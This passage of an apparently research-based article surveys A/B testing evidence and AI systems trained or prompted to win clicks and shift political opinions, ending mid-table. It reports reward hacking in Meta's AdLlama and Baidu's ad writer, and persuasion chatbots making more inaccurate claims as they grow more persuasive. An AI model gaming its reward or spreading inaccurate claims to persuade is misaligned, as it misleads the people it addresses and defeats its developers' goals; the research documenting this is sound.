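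Some large results are flukes. Kohavi and colleagues re-examined a published claim, based on 919 visits, that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements raises clicks by 55 percent. They repeated the comparison on three websites with roughly two to three million users each and measured lifts of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, none of them statistically significant. Before any of these results came in, they polled 87 experienced testers, whose median prediction was 0.1 percent and whose highest was 8.2 percent.

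### A few large winners at Bing

The most careful evidence of heavy tails comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues asked whether a company that runs many tests gains mostly from typical ideas or from rare, unpredictable successes. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), covers about 1,500 experiments on search ranking and page design, with an average of 19 million users each. The main outcome was the "success rate", the share of a user's searches that turned up what the user wanted.

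Most ideas tested at Bing had almost no effect. The average measured change in the success rate was 0.001 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.063 percent. The best idea improved the rate by 1.5 percent, about 24 standard deviations above the average, which a bell curve would almost never produce. Even tiny gains matter at Bing's scale, because its staff value a 1 percent improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

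To estimate the distribution of true effects, Azevedo and colleagues allowed for sampling error and assumed that the true effects follow a Student t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve but with adjustable tail thickness. They found the centre, width and tail coefficient α that made the 1,500 results most likely. As in a power law, a smaller α means a thicker tail. They estimated an α of 1.15 for the success rate, which means that effects twice as large are a little less than half as common. Their estimates for three other short-term measures were between 0.84 and 1.32.

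The newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the paper, which found that the top 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of the historical gains. They would have produced about 12 percent if effects followed a bell curve centred on zero. The most famous winner was a small change to the way Bing displayed ads. Nobody thought it was important, so it waited for months. It then raised revenue by 12 percent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* reports that Bing replicated the result several times, and calls such a return "about as extreme as it gets".

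Software faults can make the tails look heavy, because a broken test may produce a huge false effect. Azevedo and colleagues removed every experiment that showed signs of a fault, but they may have missed some. The exact value of α also depends on their choice of a t-distribution. Still, other researchers have found heavy tails in tests at Facebook and eBay, so the pattern is probably real.

The pattern is less clear for lasting changes in behaviour. The estimates of α were about 4 and 3.8 on two measures of long-term engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important. These estimates imply a much thinner tail, but the measures were very noisy. On one of them, sampling error alone could account for all the variation in measured effects, so the tests provide little information about its tail. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against extending their results to newer products or to very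 different fields, such as anti-poverty programmes.

### How heavy tails change the search

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes two curves based on the Bing data. One has a heavy tail, with α of about 1.31. The other is a bell curve with roughly the same mean and variance as the data. The table shows how good the median best idea would be under each curve if tests had no measurement error. It uses medians because a few very large winners would dominate the average under the heavy-tailed curve.

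| Ideas tried | Best idea, bell curve | Best idea, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026% | 0.009% |
| 100 | 0.044% | 0.059% |
| 1,000 | 0.057% | 0.35% |
| 10,000 | 0.068% | 2.0% |

With ten ideas, the bell curve gives the better winner. Going from 10 ideas to 10,000 makes the best one 2.6 times as good under the bell curve, in line with the slow growth of E(n), but more than 200 times as good under the heavy tail. The last row goes well beyond the 1,500 experiments in the data, and real effects must have an upper limit.

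Heavy tails also favour many small tests over a few precise ones. Suppose a company launches only ideas whose measured effect is at least five standard errors above zero. With m users in each test, the standard error is proportional to 1/√m, and so is the smallest effect the company can reliably detect. If effects follow a power law, those above that threshold give each test an expected value proportional to m^((α−1)/2).

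If α is 3, the exponent is 1, so a test with a tenth of the users is worth a tenth as much, and dividing the users among more ideas makes no difference. If α is 1.3, the exponent is 0.15, so a test with a tenth of the users keeps 71 percent of the value, and ten such tests are together worth about seven times as much as one large test. If α is 5, ten small tests are together worth only a tenth as much as the large one. When α is low, effects in the tail are so big that even a crude test will detect them, and more precision mostly helps with ideas that hardly matter.

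This approximation exaggerates the benefit at Bing's actual scale. In the passage the newsletter quotes, Azevedo and colleagues estimate that testing 20 percent more ideas on the same number of users would raise productivity by about 17 percent. Even a "small" test at Bing has at least a million users. The 919 visits behind the rounded-corner claim were far too few, since the sampling error alone was about a quarter of the original click rate.

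The shape of the tail also affects how much a tester should discount a winner's score. Under the bell curve in the table, the tester should cut every measured gain from a typical Bing experiment to roughly 40 percent of its size. Under the heavy tail, a small gain is probably luck, even if it is barely significant, and the tester should cut it much more, while a huge gain is probably real and needs little correction.

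### Upworthy's headlines

Headlines are closer to persuasive messages than search rankings are. Upworthy, the viral media company, ran 32,487 experiments between January 2013 and April 2015. Each experiment showed visitors different headlines and images for the same story and counted clicks. Upworthy expected very good headlines to be rare, and told its writers that after 24 weaker attempts the 25th could be "a gift from the headline gods". It tested an average of 4.3 headlines per story, according to Nieman Lab.

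Its tests were too small to identify such a headline reliably unless it got far more clicks than the others. In a large subset of the experiments, about 105,000 versions received 5.7 million clicks from 370 million views. Each version averaged roughly 3,500 views and 54 clicks, a click rate of 1.5 percent. Chance typically moves a count of 54 by about 14 percent in either direction, so one headline needed nearly 40 percent more clicks than another for the difference to be statistically significant.

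Combining thousands of tests reveals much smaller patterns. In Upworthy's headline tests, negative words raised click rates and positive words lowered them, although its writers used slightly more positive words than negative ones. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3 percent in relative terms, or one extra click per 2,800 views. An effect this small can be useful to a publisher with millions of readers, but it is a weak guide to which of four headlines will get the most clicks.

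Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, reports that its creators later found problems in the data, so findings based on the whole archive need some caution.

### Obama's 2012 fundraising emails

Barack Obama's 2012 campaign raised $690 million online, most of it through emails that it tested constantly. The team divided its mailing list into segments, such as past donors and non-donors, and tried several messages on a random sample from each segment. It then tested three subject lines with the winning message and sent the best combination to everyone else (MarketingSherpa, 2013). According to MediaPost's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual Testing*, the campaign sent messages to 166 segments on one day in October, and 84 of those mailings were A/B tests.

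In the best-known test by Obama's digital team, on June 26, the subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 other variants. Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails* reports a projection that the best version would raise $2.5 million from the full list and the worst less than $500,000. The email raised more than $2.6 million, according to Talking Points Memo's *Team Obama Tested Subject Lines In Fundraising Emails*. That total was close to the projection, so luck probably explains little of the winner's lead.

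A bell curve can easily produce a fivefold gap between the best and worst versions, so the gap does not imply a heavy tail. If 18 versions came from a bell curve with a mean of $1.5 million and a standard deviation of $560,000, the best would raise about $2.5 million on average and the worst about $480,000. The best would then raise about 1.7 times as much as an average version. The standard deviation would be 0.37 times the mean, compared with 0.51 for the political ads studied by Hewitt and colleagues. The test was spectacular because the mailing list was so large and the best version was compared with the worst. It is also famous because it turned out so well, while the campaign's less dramatic tests received no such attention.

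The people on the list had already given the campaign their email addresses, and many had donated. A good subject line got more of them to open the message and donate that day, without changing their view of Obama. Some may have donated later anyway. If the average gift was $50 and the list had ten million names, the $2 million gap between the best and worst subject lines would come from only 40,000 people, or 0.4 percent of the list. Persuading an opponent is a different task, because the message has to overcome an existing opinion instead of prompting people to act on one.

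The winning styles also became less effective over time. The campaign's email director, Toby Fallsgraff, said that the best subject line overall was "Hey", but told MediaPost that novelty could be "highly fleeting", so the team had to keep testing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Uglier Campaign Fundraising Emails Make More Money* reports that ugly formatting and swearing also worked well. A style that works because it looks unusual in an inbox stops working once every campaign uses it, which limits how far repeated testing can build on earlier winners.

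### Are there heavy tails in persuasion?

The evidence for heavy tails comes from product changes and clicks. No one appears to have estimated a tail coefficient for messages' effects on opinions or votes, and the best archive of political ads gives little sign of a heavy tail.

Even the largest spread that Hewitt and colleagues found, in the 2018 races, was only 0.03 standard units, compared with 0.043 for the website variations before removing sampling error. Their method measures how much ads differ overall and doesn't estimate how often extreme effects occur, but a few ads with very large effects would have increased the spread. If just one of the archive's 292 ads from the 2020 presidential race had moved vote choice by 12 points, it would have pushed the spread to about 0.65 points, above the top of their confidence interval (0.50). The top 2 percent of those ads, about six of them,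 would each have had to move vote choice by about 31 points to account for three quarters of the total effect, as the top 2 percent did at Bing.

There are also reasons to expect thinner tails in persuasion. A change to a web page can remove an obstacle, such as a confusing form or a hard-to-find button, that was stopping many people from doing what they already wanted to do. Few political opinions depend on an obstacle that a 30-second video could remove. Ads for the same candidate also tend to make similar arguments, while engineers can change almost any part of a website.

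A less extreme tail remains possible. Testing a few hundred ads would probably miss a message that works ten times as well as the average but turns up once in several thousand attempts. Professional campaigns also test a narrow range of messages, mostly short videos in a familiar style, so their archives can't rule out that an untested kind of message would work much better.

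## Meta's ad-writing model trained on clicks

Meta used millions of past comparisons between ads to train AdLlama, a language model that writes ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model raised click rates by 6.7 percent in a ten-week test. Upworthy and the Obama campaign used each test only to pick the best headline or email from a fixed pool, whereas Meta's training is meant to raise μ, the average quality of a draft.

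AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a tool in Meta's software for buying ads. An advertiser types in a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing ones more often. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, learned to imitate ads that a larger language model had rewritten following instructions such as "make actionable". A second version also learned from examples by paid human writers. Neither learned from data on which ads people clicked.

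### Learning what gets clicks

Many advertisers had already tried several human-written texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Jiang and colleagues formed about 7 million pairs of such texts, each with at least 2,000 views, and marked the one with the higher click rate as the winner. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives every text a score r. The scores translate into a prediction for any two texts A and B:

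probability that A gets the higher click rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scoring to make the actual winners as probable as possible. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting click rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

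On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, only a little better than chance. Some of its errors come from noise in the data, since a text with 2,000 views gets only about 60 clicks, barely more than an Upworthy headline gets. Some texts may also have won because divergent delivery showed them to more responsive people, not because they were better written.

A score that predicts clicks only weakly can still be useful when drafts cost almost nothing. If scores and click rates both follow bell curves, 57 percent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Picking the top-scoring of 100 drafts would then raise the click rate by about 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 if the score predicted click rates perfectly.

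### Training the writer

In the next stage, the model rewrote ads from a large collection, the reward model scored the results, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of text more likely. For an original ad x and a rewritten version y, the training maximized the average value of:

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

The first term is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model differs from the imitation model it started as. It is zero if both models would write every text with the same probability, and it grows as the model becomes more likely to write texts that the imitation model would rarely write. The last term penalizes long texts, because the model otherwise tended to write too much. β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

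The penalties did not fully prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward. Past a certain point in training, the score kept rising while the writing became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version of the model, guided by a small number of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data.

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger form of this problem at the Chinese search company Baidu, which trained its own ad writer on predicted conversions (purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants). When the model was rewarded only for length and format, its ads had a predicted conversion rate of 0.13 percent. Adding a reward for conversions raised the rate to 0.45 percent, but the ads became much more alike, and their score for accuracy, relevance and compliance with advertising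 rules fell from 0.88 to 0.66. The final system also rewarded variety and accuracy, which fixed both problems but lowered the predicted rate to 0.20 percent. About three quarters of the predicted gain had therefore depended on text that Baidu would not want to publish.

### The test on Facebook

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the second imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the click rate from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 percent, or about two extra clicks per thousand views. The relative gain of 6.7 percent is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but its confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 13 percent.

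Before adjustment, the gain was 13 percent, from a click rate of 3.04 percent for the imitation model to 3.44 percent for AdLlama. The 6.7 percent figure adjusts for each advertiser's past click rate, industry, budget and other characteristics. About half of the raw gain probably came from chance differences between the two groups of advertisers, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate.

Both groups had an AI tool, so the test measures what training on clicks adds to an AI writer, not whether either model writes better ads than people do. The advertisers could also ignore the suggestions, and only 26 percent of them had created an ad with AI text in the months before the test. If use remained that low, AdLlama's effect on the ads it wrote was considerably larger than 6.7 percent.

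Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more ad variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8) but about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because Meta's delivery system had more versions of each ad to choose from.

The extra variations probably explain only a small part of the gain. Before the test, these advertisers averaged about three variations per ad. Adding 18.5 percent more raises the expected click rate of the best variation by only about 0.1 standard deviations. If the texts' true click rates had a standard deviation of 10 percent of the average, and the system always found the best text, the extra variations would increase the click rate by about 1 percent. Most of the 6.7 percent gain therefore probably came from better text and any help Meta's algorithm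 gave by finding suitable viewers for it.

### Why clicks are not sales

Jiang and colleagues used the click rate as a proxy for purchases because purchases are rare and make a much noisier measure. If the extra visitors buy as often as the others, 6.7 percent more clicks means 6.7 percent more sales from the ad. But text that overpromises can attract people who leave as soon as they see the product or its price. Ads can also increase sales without getting more clicks, as the personality-matched ads did in the beauty retailer's campaign.

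Directly measuring the effect of ads on sales is hard, even with large experiments. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, involving $2.8 million of advertising in total. Most reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. According to a World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the paper, only 10 of the 25 were large enough to detect whether the ads had any effect, and only 3 were large enough to distinguish a return of zero from a return of 50 percent.

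An ad's effect on sales is hard to detect because most people buy nothing in a given week while a few spend a lot. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual sales is commonly ten times the mean. With that much variation, a test needs about 630,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an ad that raises sales by 5 percent. An ad that is 6.7 percent more effective would raise sales by 5.3 percent, and detecting the difference between the two ads would take about 140 million people in each group.

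*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an experiment on one day of promotional phone notifications, which an online retailer sent to 13.7 million customers in December 2023. In the treatment half, about 40 percent of customers received AI-written messages. Everyone else received messages written by people. Sales were 1.6 percent higher in the treatment half, with a confidence interval from about −5 to +8 percent. The share of customers who bought anything, which is less noisy because it ignores how much they spent, was 3.0 percent higher, a statistically significant difference. Only about 0.16 percent of customers bought anything, so this amounts to about one extra buyer per 20,000 customers.

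Advertisers often compare people who saw an ad with similar people who did not, instead of running an experiment. *Close Enough?* checks this method against 663 experiments at Facebook, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For outcomes close to a sale, such as purchases, the median true effect in the experiments was an increase of 5 percent. The comparison method's estimate was 24 percent with machine-learning adjustments and 64 percent with simpler matching. Many of the people Facebook picks to see an ad would have bought the product anyway.

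### Field tests since AdLlama

AdLlama was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, small even for 2024 and far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Reported gains are much larger in some later tests of AI-made ads, but most of those tests compared different things than the AdLlama test did.

The most striking results come from Meta. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) had an off-the-shelf language model write variations on human-written messages. A reward model trained on past tests ranked the variations, and the language model used the ranking to revise its best attempt. The messages that passed human review were then tested live against the human-written ones. The last column of the table shows how much more engagement, such as email opens, the best AI message got than the best human one.

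| Campaign | Human versions | AI versions | Recipients | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First promotional email | 10 | 40 | 5.1 million | 45.1% |
| Phone notification | 3 | 10 | 2.7 million | 46.7% |
| Second promotional email | 7 | 25 | 2.1 million | 36.2% |

These figures cannot be compared with AdLlama's 6.7 percent. They compare the best of many AI messages with the best of a few human ones, while AdLlama's figure is an average over all the ads that thousands of advertisers ran. AI versions took the top six places in the first email test, but 40 of the 50 entries were AI versions, so this would happen about one time in four even if the AI and human emails were equally good. At most half of the AI emails beat the average human one.

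Still, having more entries does not easily explain a 45 percent lead. If both kinds of email had followed the same bell curve, the best of 40 would on average have beaten the best of 10 by less than 45 percent, however much the emails varied. Chance probably had little effect on the measurements either, since each version went to tens of thousands of recipients. The AI probably wrote many ordinary emails and a few exceptional ones, similar to the pattern among ideas tested at Bing.

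The reward model failed to identify the exceptional texts. The text it ranked first finished 43rd of 50 in the live test, and it had ranked the winner 19th. In a separate check with an independent reward model, one round of revision improved the texts, but second and third rounds lost part of the gain. The live test was therefore essential, and an advertiser without millions of recipients could not run one like it. Lee and colleagues did not report sales.

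Tests of AI-made images give mixed results. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a study by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, who used test results to guide a search for Instagram images for an outdoor-activities company. Their images had a click rate of 0.98 percent, against 0.65 percent for a professional designer's and 0.78 percent for AI images chosen only for their looks. Eighteen months later, during a busy booking season, the AI images had a click rate of 3.38 percent, against 3.24 percent for the company's current human-made campaign, so their relative lead over the human-made ads had shrunk from 51 percent to 4 percent. Perhaps the advantage had worn off, the later human-made ads were better, or people planning a trip were likely to click whatever the ad looked like.

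On the ad network Taboola, the average click rate in 2023 was 0.76 percent for ads with AI-made images and 0.65 percent for ads with human-made ones. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between the two types among ads that the same advertiser launched on the same day in the same campaign. AI images did better only when they did not look AI-made. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports up to 19 percent more clicks for ads made entirely by AI than for ads by human experts, but no significant gain when AI modified a human design. Telling people that an ad was AI-made cut clicks by 31.5 percent.

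AI can also do worse than people when it lacks training for the task. In January 2024, Fang and colleagues used a model with no special training in advertising to write titles for Google ads and tested them on 1.2 million products. The AI titles got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' own. Sales were also 4.5 percent lower, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Gains from a better model may also overlap with what a platform already does. *Creative4U* (2025) compared an AI system that picks promising ad images with an older selection method. The AI system raised clicks by 2.4 percent on its own, but by only 1.32 percent when the platform's usual ranking software made the final choice.

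Baidu's live test is the closest match to AdLlama's, because it allows a comparison between training on performance and training by imitation. Wang and colleagues report that their final model raised the share of ad views leading to a conversion by 9.19 percent over an older system, while an imitation-trained model raised it by 5.25 percent. This implies that reinforcement learning added about 3.7 percent over imitation training. That gain is no larger than AdLlama's, although it is in conversions instead of clicks. Baidu's model was also small, with 8 billion parameters. No one appears to have published a similar field test with one of the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether training on performance would improve a stronger model more, or less because its first drafts are already good.

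## Chatbots trained and prompted to persuade

Meta trained its ad-writing model on clicks, but a developer with enough survey participants can train a model directly on changes of opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, did this as part of three experiments led from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political positions. The reported total of 76,977 participants counts many people more than once because they took part in more than one experiment, and the number of different individuals was 42,357.

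Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to exchange at least two messages and earned nothing extra for continuing, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Across all conditions, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. That is several times the effect of the candidate ads in Swayable's archive, though people probably hold firmer views on candidates than on most policies.

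### Picking the best reply at every turn

The most elaborate method was best-of-n selection. Hackenburg and colleagues first collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, along with how far each person's opinion moved. They used these to train a reward model, itself a version of GPT-4o, to predict that change from an unfinished conversation. Each time a participant wrote something, the chatbot drafted 12 possible replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one for which the reward model predicted the largest effect. AdLlama's training changed the model that wrote the ads, whereas this method selects among a model's replies without changing the model.

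The filter raised the average effect of two open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. These were a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The small version went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On commercial models from OpenAI and xAI, the filter added only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8. It had no detectable effect on them in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third.

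The extra drafts in the third experiment should have increased the gain by only about 15 percent, since E(n) is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that selection helped the commercial models less because their developers had already trained them to answer consistently, so their drafts differed less. Poor scoring seems a less likely explanation, because the reward model was trained on GPT-4o's conversations and should have scored GPT-4o's drafts at least as accurately as Llama's.

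If scores follow a bell curve, drafting 1,000 replies per turn would double the gain on the Llama models to about 4.6 points. But this assumes that the reward model is as accurate for unusual replies as for typical ones, and AdLlama's training showed that high scores can come from errors in the reward. Making the drafts more varied might help more than adding drafts. In these experiments, all the drafts in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that using the reward model to choose between strategies would work better.

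The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is, again, luck. Some conversations succeed because the participant was ready to change their mind, and a model learns little about how to argue from imitating those conversations.

The latest study of such training found the opposite pattern. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The researchers started with a small Llama model already trained on conspiracy websites. Training it on examples of persuasive arguments increased the average change of opinion from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, or 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs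 of stronger and weaker arguments, then added only 0.03 standard deviations.

The starting model may have been a poor persuader, which would leave more room for imitation to help. The pairs for preference optimization also came from the same collection as the examples, so they may have added little new information. With about 175 people per group, the true benefit of preference optimization could be as large as 0.24 standard deviations. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, although its untargeted messages had moved opinions by about 6 points in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the whole study. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not register their plans in advance.

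### What else made chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared reply selection with several other changes. The table shows, in points, the effect without each change and how much the change added.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 | 48% |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 52% |
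| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 37% |
| Reply selection, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Instruction to use information | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Reply selection, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (not significant) | 4% |

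The article gives the first relative gain as 41 percent, but 2.9 points on top of 6.1 is 48 percent.

The information prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, was the most persuasive of eight prompts that the researchers assigned at random. It beat a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points. Two techniques borrowed from human campaigners, moral reframing (tying the argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own views before arguing), did worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these techniques may work less well when software uses them, for instance because people find AI less empathic. Researchers still favour the information strategy, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a later contest in which the AI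 used it.

Larger models were generally more persuasive. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by only 1.2 points. Among the commercial models, however, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat two models that the researchers believed to be much larger. It differed from the August 2024 version mainly in its post-training, which OpenAI has not described in detail. The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions is about as large as the gain that the study's trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

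The researchers tried three ways of personalizing, including adding the participant's own explanation of their view to the prompt and training the reward model on age, party and other characteristics. None added more than a point. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a narrow confidence interval (0.22 to 0.64) because there were so many participants, so personalization probably helps, but not much.

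Most of the methods that increased persuasion also led the model to make more claims that could be checked. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this does not establish that the claims themselves caused the persuasion.

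### The best combination

The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the change of opinion for each combination of language model, training, prompt and personalization. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the actual effect averaged 15.9 points, 69 percent more than in the average condition. The researchers did not test the strongest combination in a separate trial, but each prediction came from a model fitted to other conversations, which guards against the winner's curse. The margin of error is still probably more than a point in either direction.

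Some of the figures changed between the July 2025 preprint and the manuscript accepted by *Science*:

| | Average condition | Best combination, preprint | Best combination, *Science* manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Effect on initial opponents, in points | 15.2 | 26.5 | 26.1 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% | 30.0% |

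The manuscript still describes the effect on opponents as 74.3 percent above average, which matches the preprint's figure, but the revised figure implies about 72 percent. None of this affects the conclusions. The revision is somewhat more favorable to personalization, which it presents as a real but small advantage, and it no longer opens by contradicting "popular concerns".

Opponents shift more on average under every condition because they have more room to move towards the chatbot's position. Their shift of 26 points on a 100-point scale also need not make them supporters, since someone who moves from 15 to 41 still disagrees.

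### What was left after a month

In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later. The effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 on a set of ten issues, and from 9.0 to 3.8 on a much broader set. People therefore kept 36 to 42 percent of the initial change, which is a good result for a single conversation of a few minutes.

The effect of the 200-word text lasted better, falling from 6.1 points to 3.0, almost the same as what remained of the conversation's effect. Conversation's advantage had nearly disappeared, although the estimate is imprecise and a lasting advantage of nearly 2 points is possible. The 41 to 52 percent advantage reported in the article applies only to opinions measured immediately afterwards.

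Nobody has measured how long the effect of the best combination lasts, because the follow-up used GPT-4o without reply selection. If the same share of the effect persisted as in that follow-up, 15.9 points would shrink to about 6 or 7 after a month. Fact-heavy arguments might have a longer-lasting effect than others if people remember the facts, or a shorter one if 22 claims in nine minutes are too many to take in.

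### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the models on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted scores of 50 or below as inaccurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, so the method seems reasonably sound.

Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The information prompt cut the share of accurate claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78 to 62 percent. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. Reply selection lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitating successful conversations, which brought no clear gain in persuasion, raised it by 4.9 points.

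The number of inaccurate claims rose more sharply than their percentage, because the most persuasive conversations also contained about four times as many claims overall. An average conversation had roughly one inaccurate claim, while one under the best combination had almost seven.

This pattern could mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, or that models make more mistakes when they produce more claims. Two pieces of evidence favour the second explanation. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive (by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance). Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

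However, the fabrication test was weak. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, far less than the 14-point gap between the average and the best combination. A slightly less truthful chatbot did not persuade noticeably better, but a thoroughly dishonest one might. The comparison across conditions covers a wider range, but the researchers did not randomly assign the number of false claims.

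If inaccuracy is a by-product, better models should be able to avoid it, and there are signs that they can. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that disclose their intent to persuade, reports that a newer model made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, yet 95.7 percent of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. This is only one model, but its persuasion did not depend mainly on false claims.

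### Chatbots against campaign ads

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with the kind of ads campaigns already buy, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not do. It reports two survey experiments with about 10,400 people in total. In the first, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, which the researchers chose because it had worked very well in earlier research. Both the chatbot and the video raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

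The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign ads on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Claude was no more persuasive than the ads, and slightly less persuasive when agreement was measured on a finer scale.

Short videos also produced double-digit effects in these results, although the candidate ads in Swayable's surveys moved opinion by only a point or two. Much of the difference between a 1-point ad and a 10-point chatbot therefore comes from the subject and how the researchers measured opinion.

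A year later, newer models beat the ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. In August 2025, the chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for an ad. They also lowered support for a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an ad.

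The minimum-wage comparison is less reliable because the ad failed to load. Chen, Kalla and Le instead used the ad's effect from the 2025 study, 9.7 points, and adjusted it to 5.9 to account for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots had a larger effect than the ad with either figure, but the gap is about half as large without the adjustment.

Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement to more capable models. They may be right, but the instructions changed too. The 2025 prompts told Claude to listen actively, show compassion and build rapport, an approach close to the deep canvassing that did worse than a basic prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The newer chatbots received either a plain request to persuade or the information prompt. They also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation in August 2025 compared with 258 and 281 in the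 earlier experiments.

### A prompt that helps one model and hurts another

Chen, Kalla and Le used the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall benefit. The table shows each model's effects in percentage points. In the November experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing opinion.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
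|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
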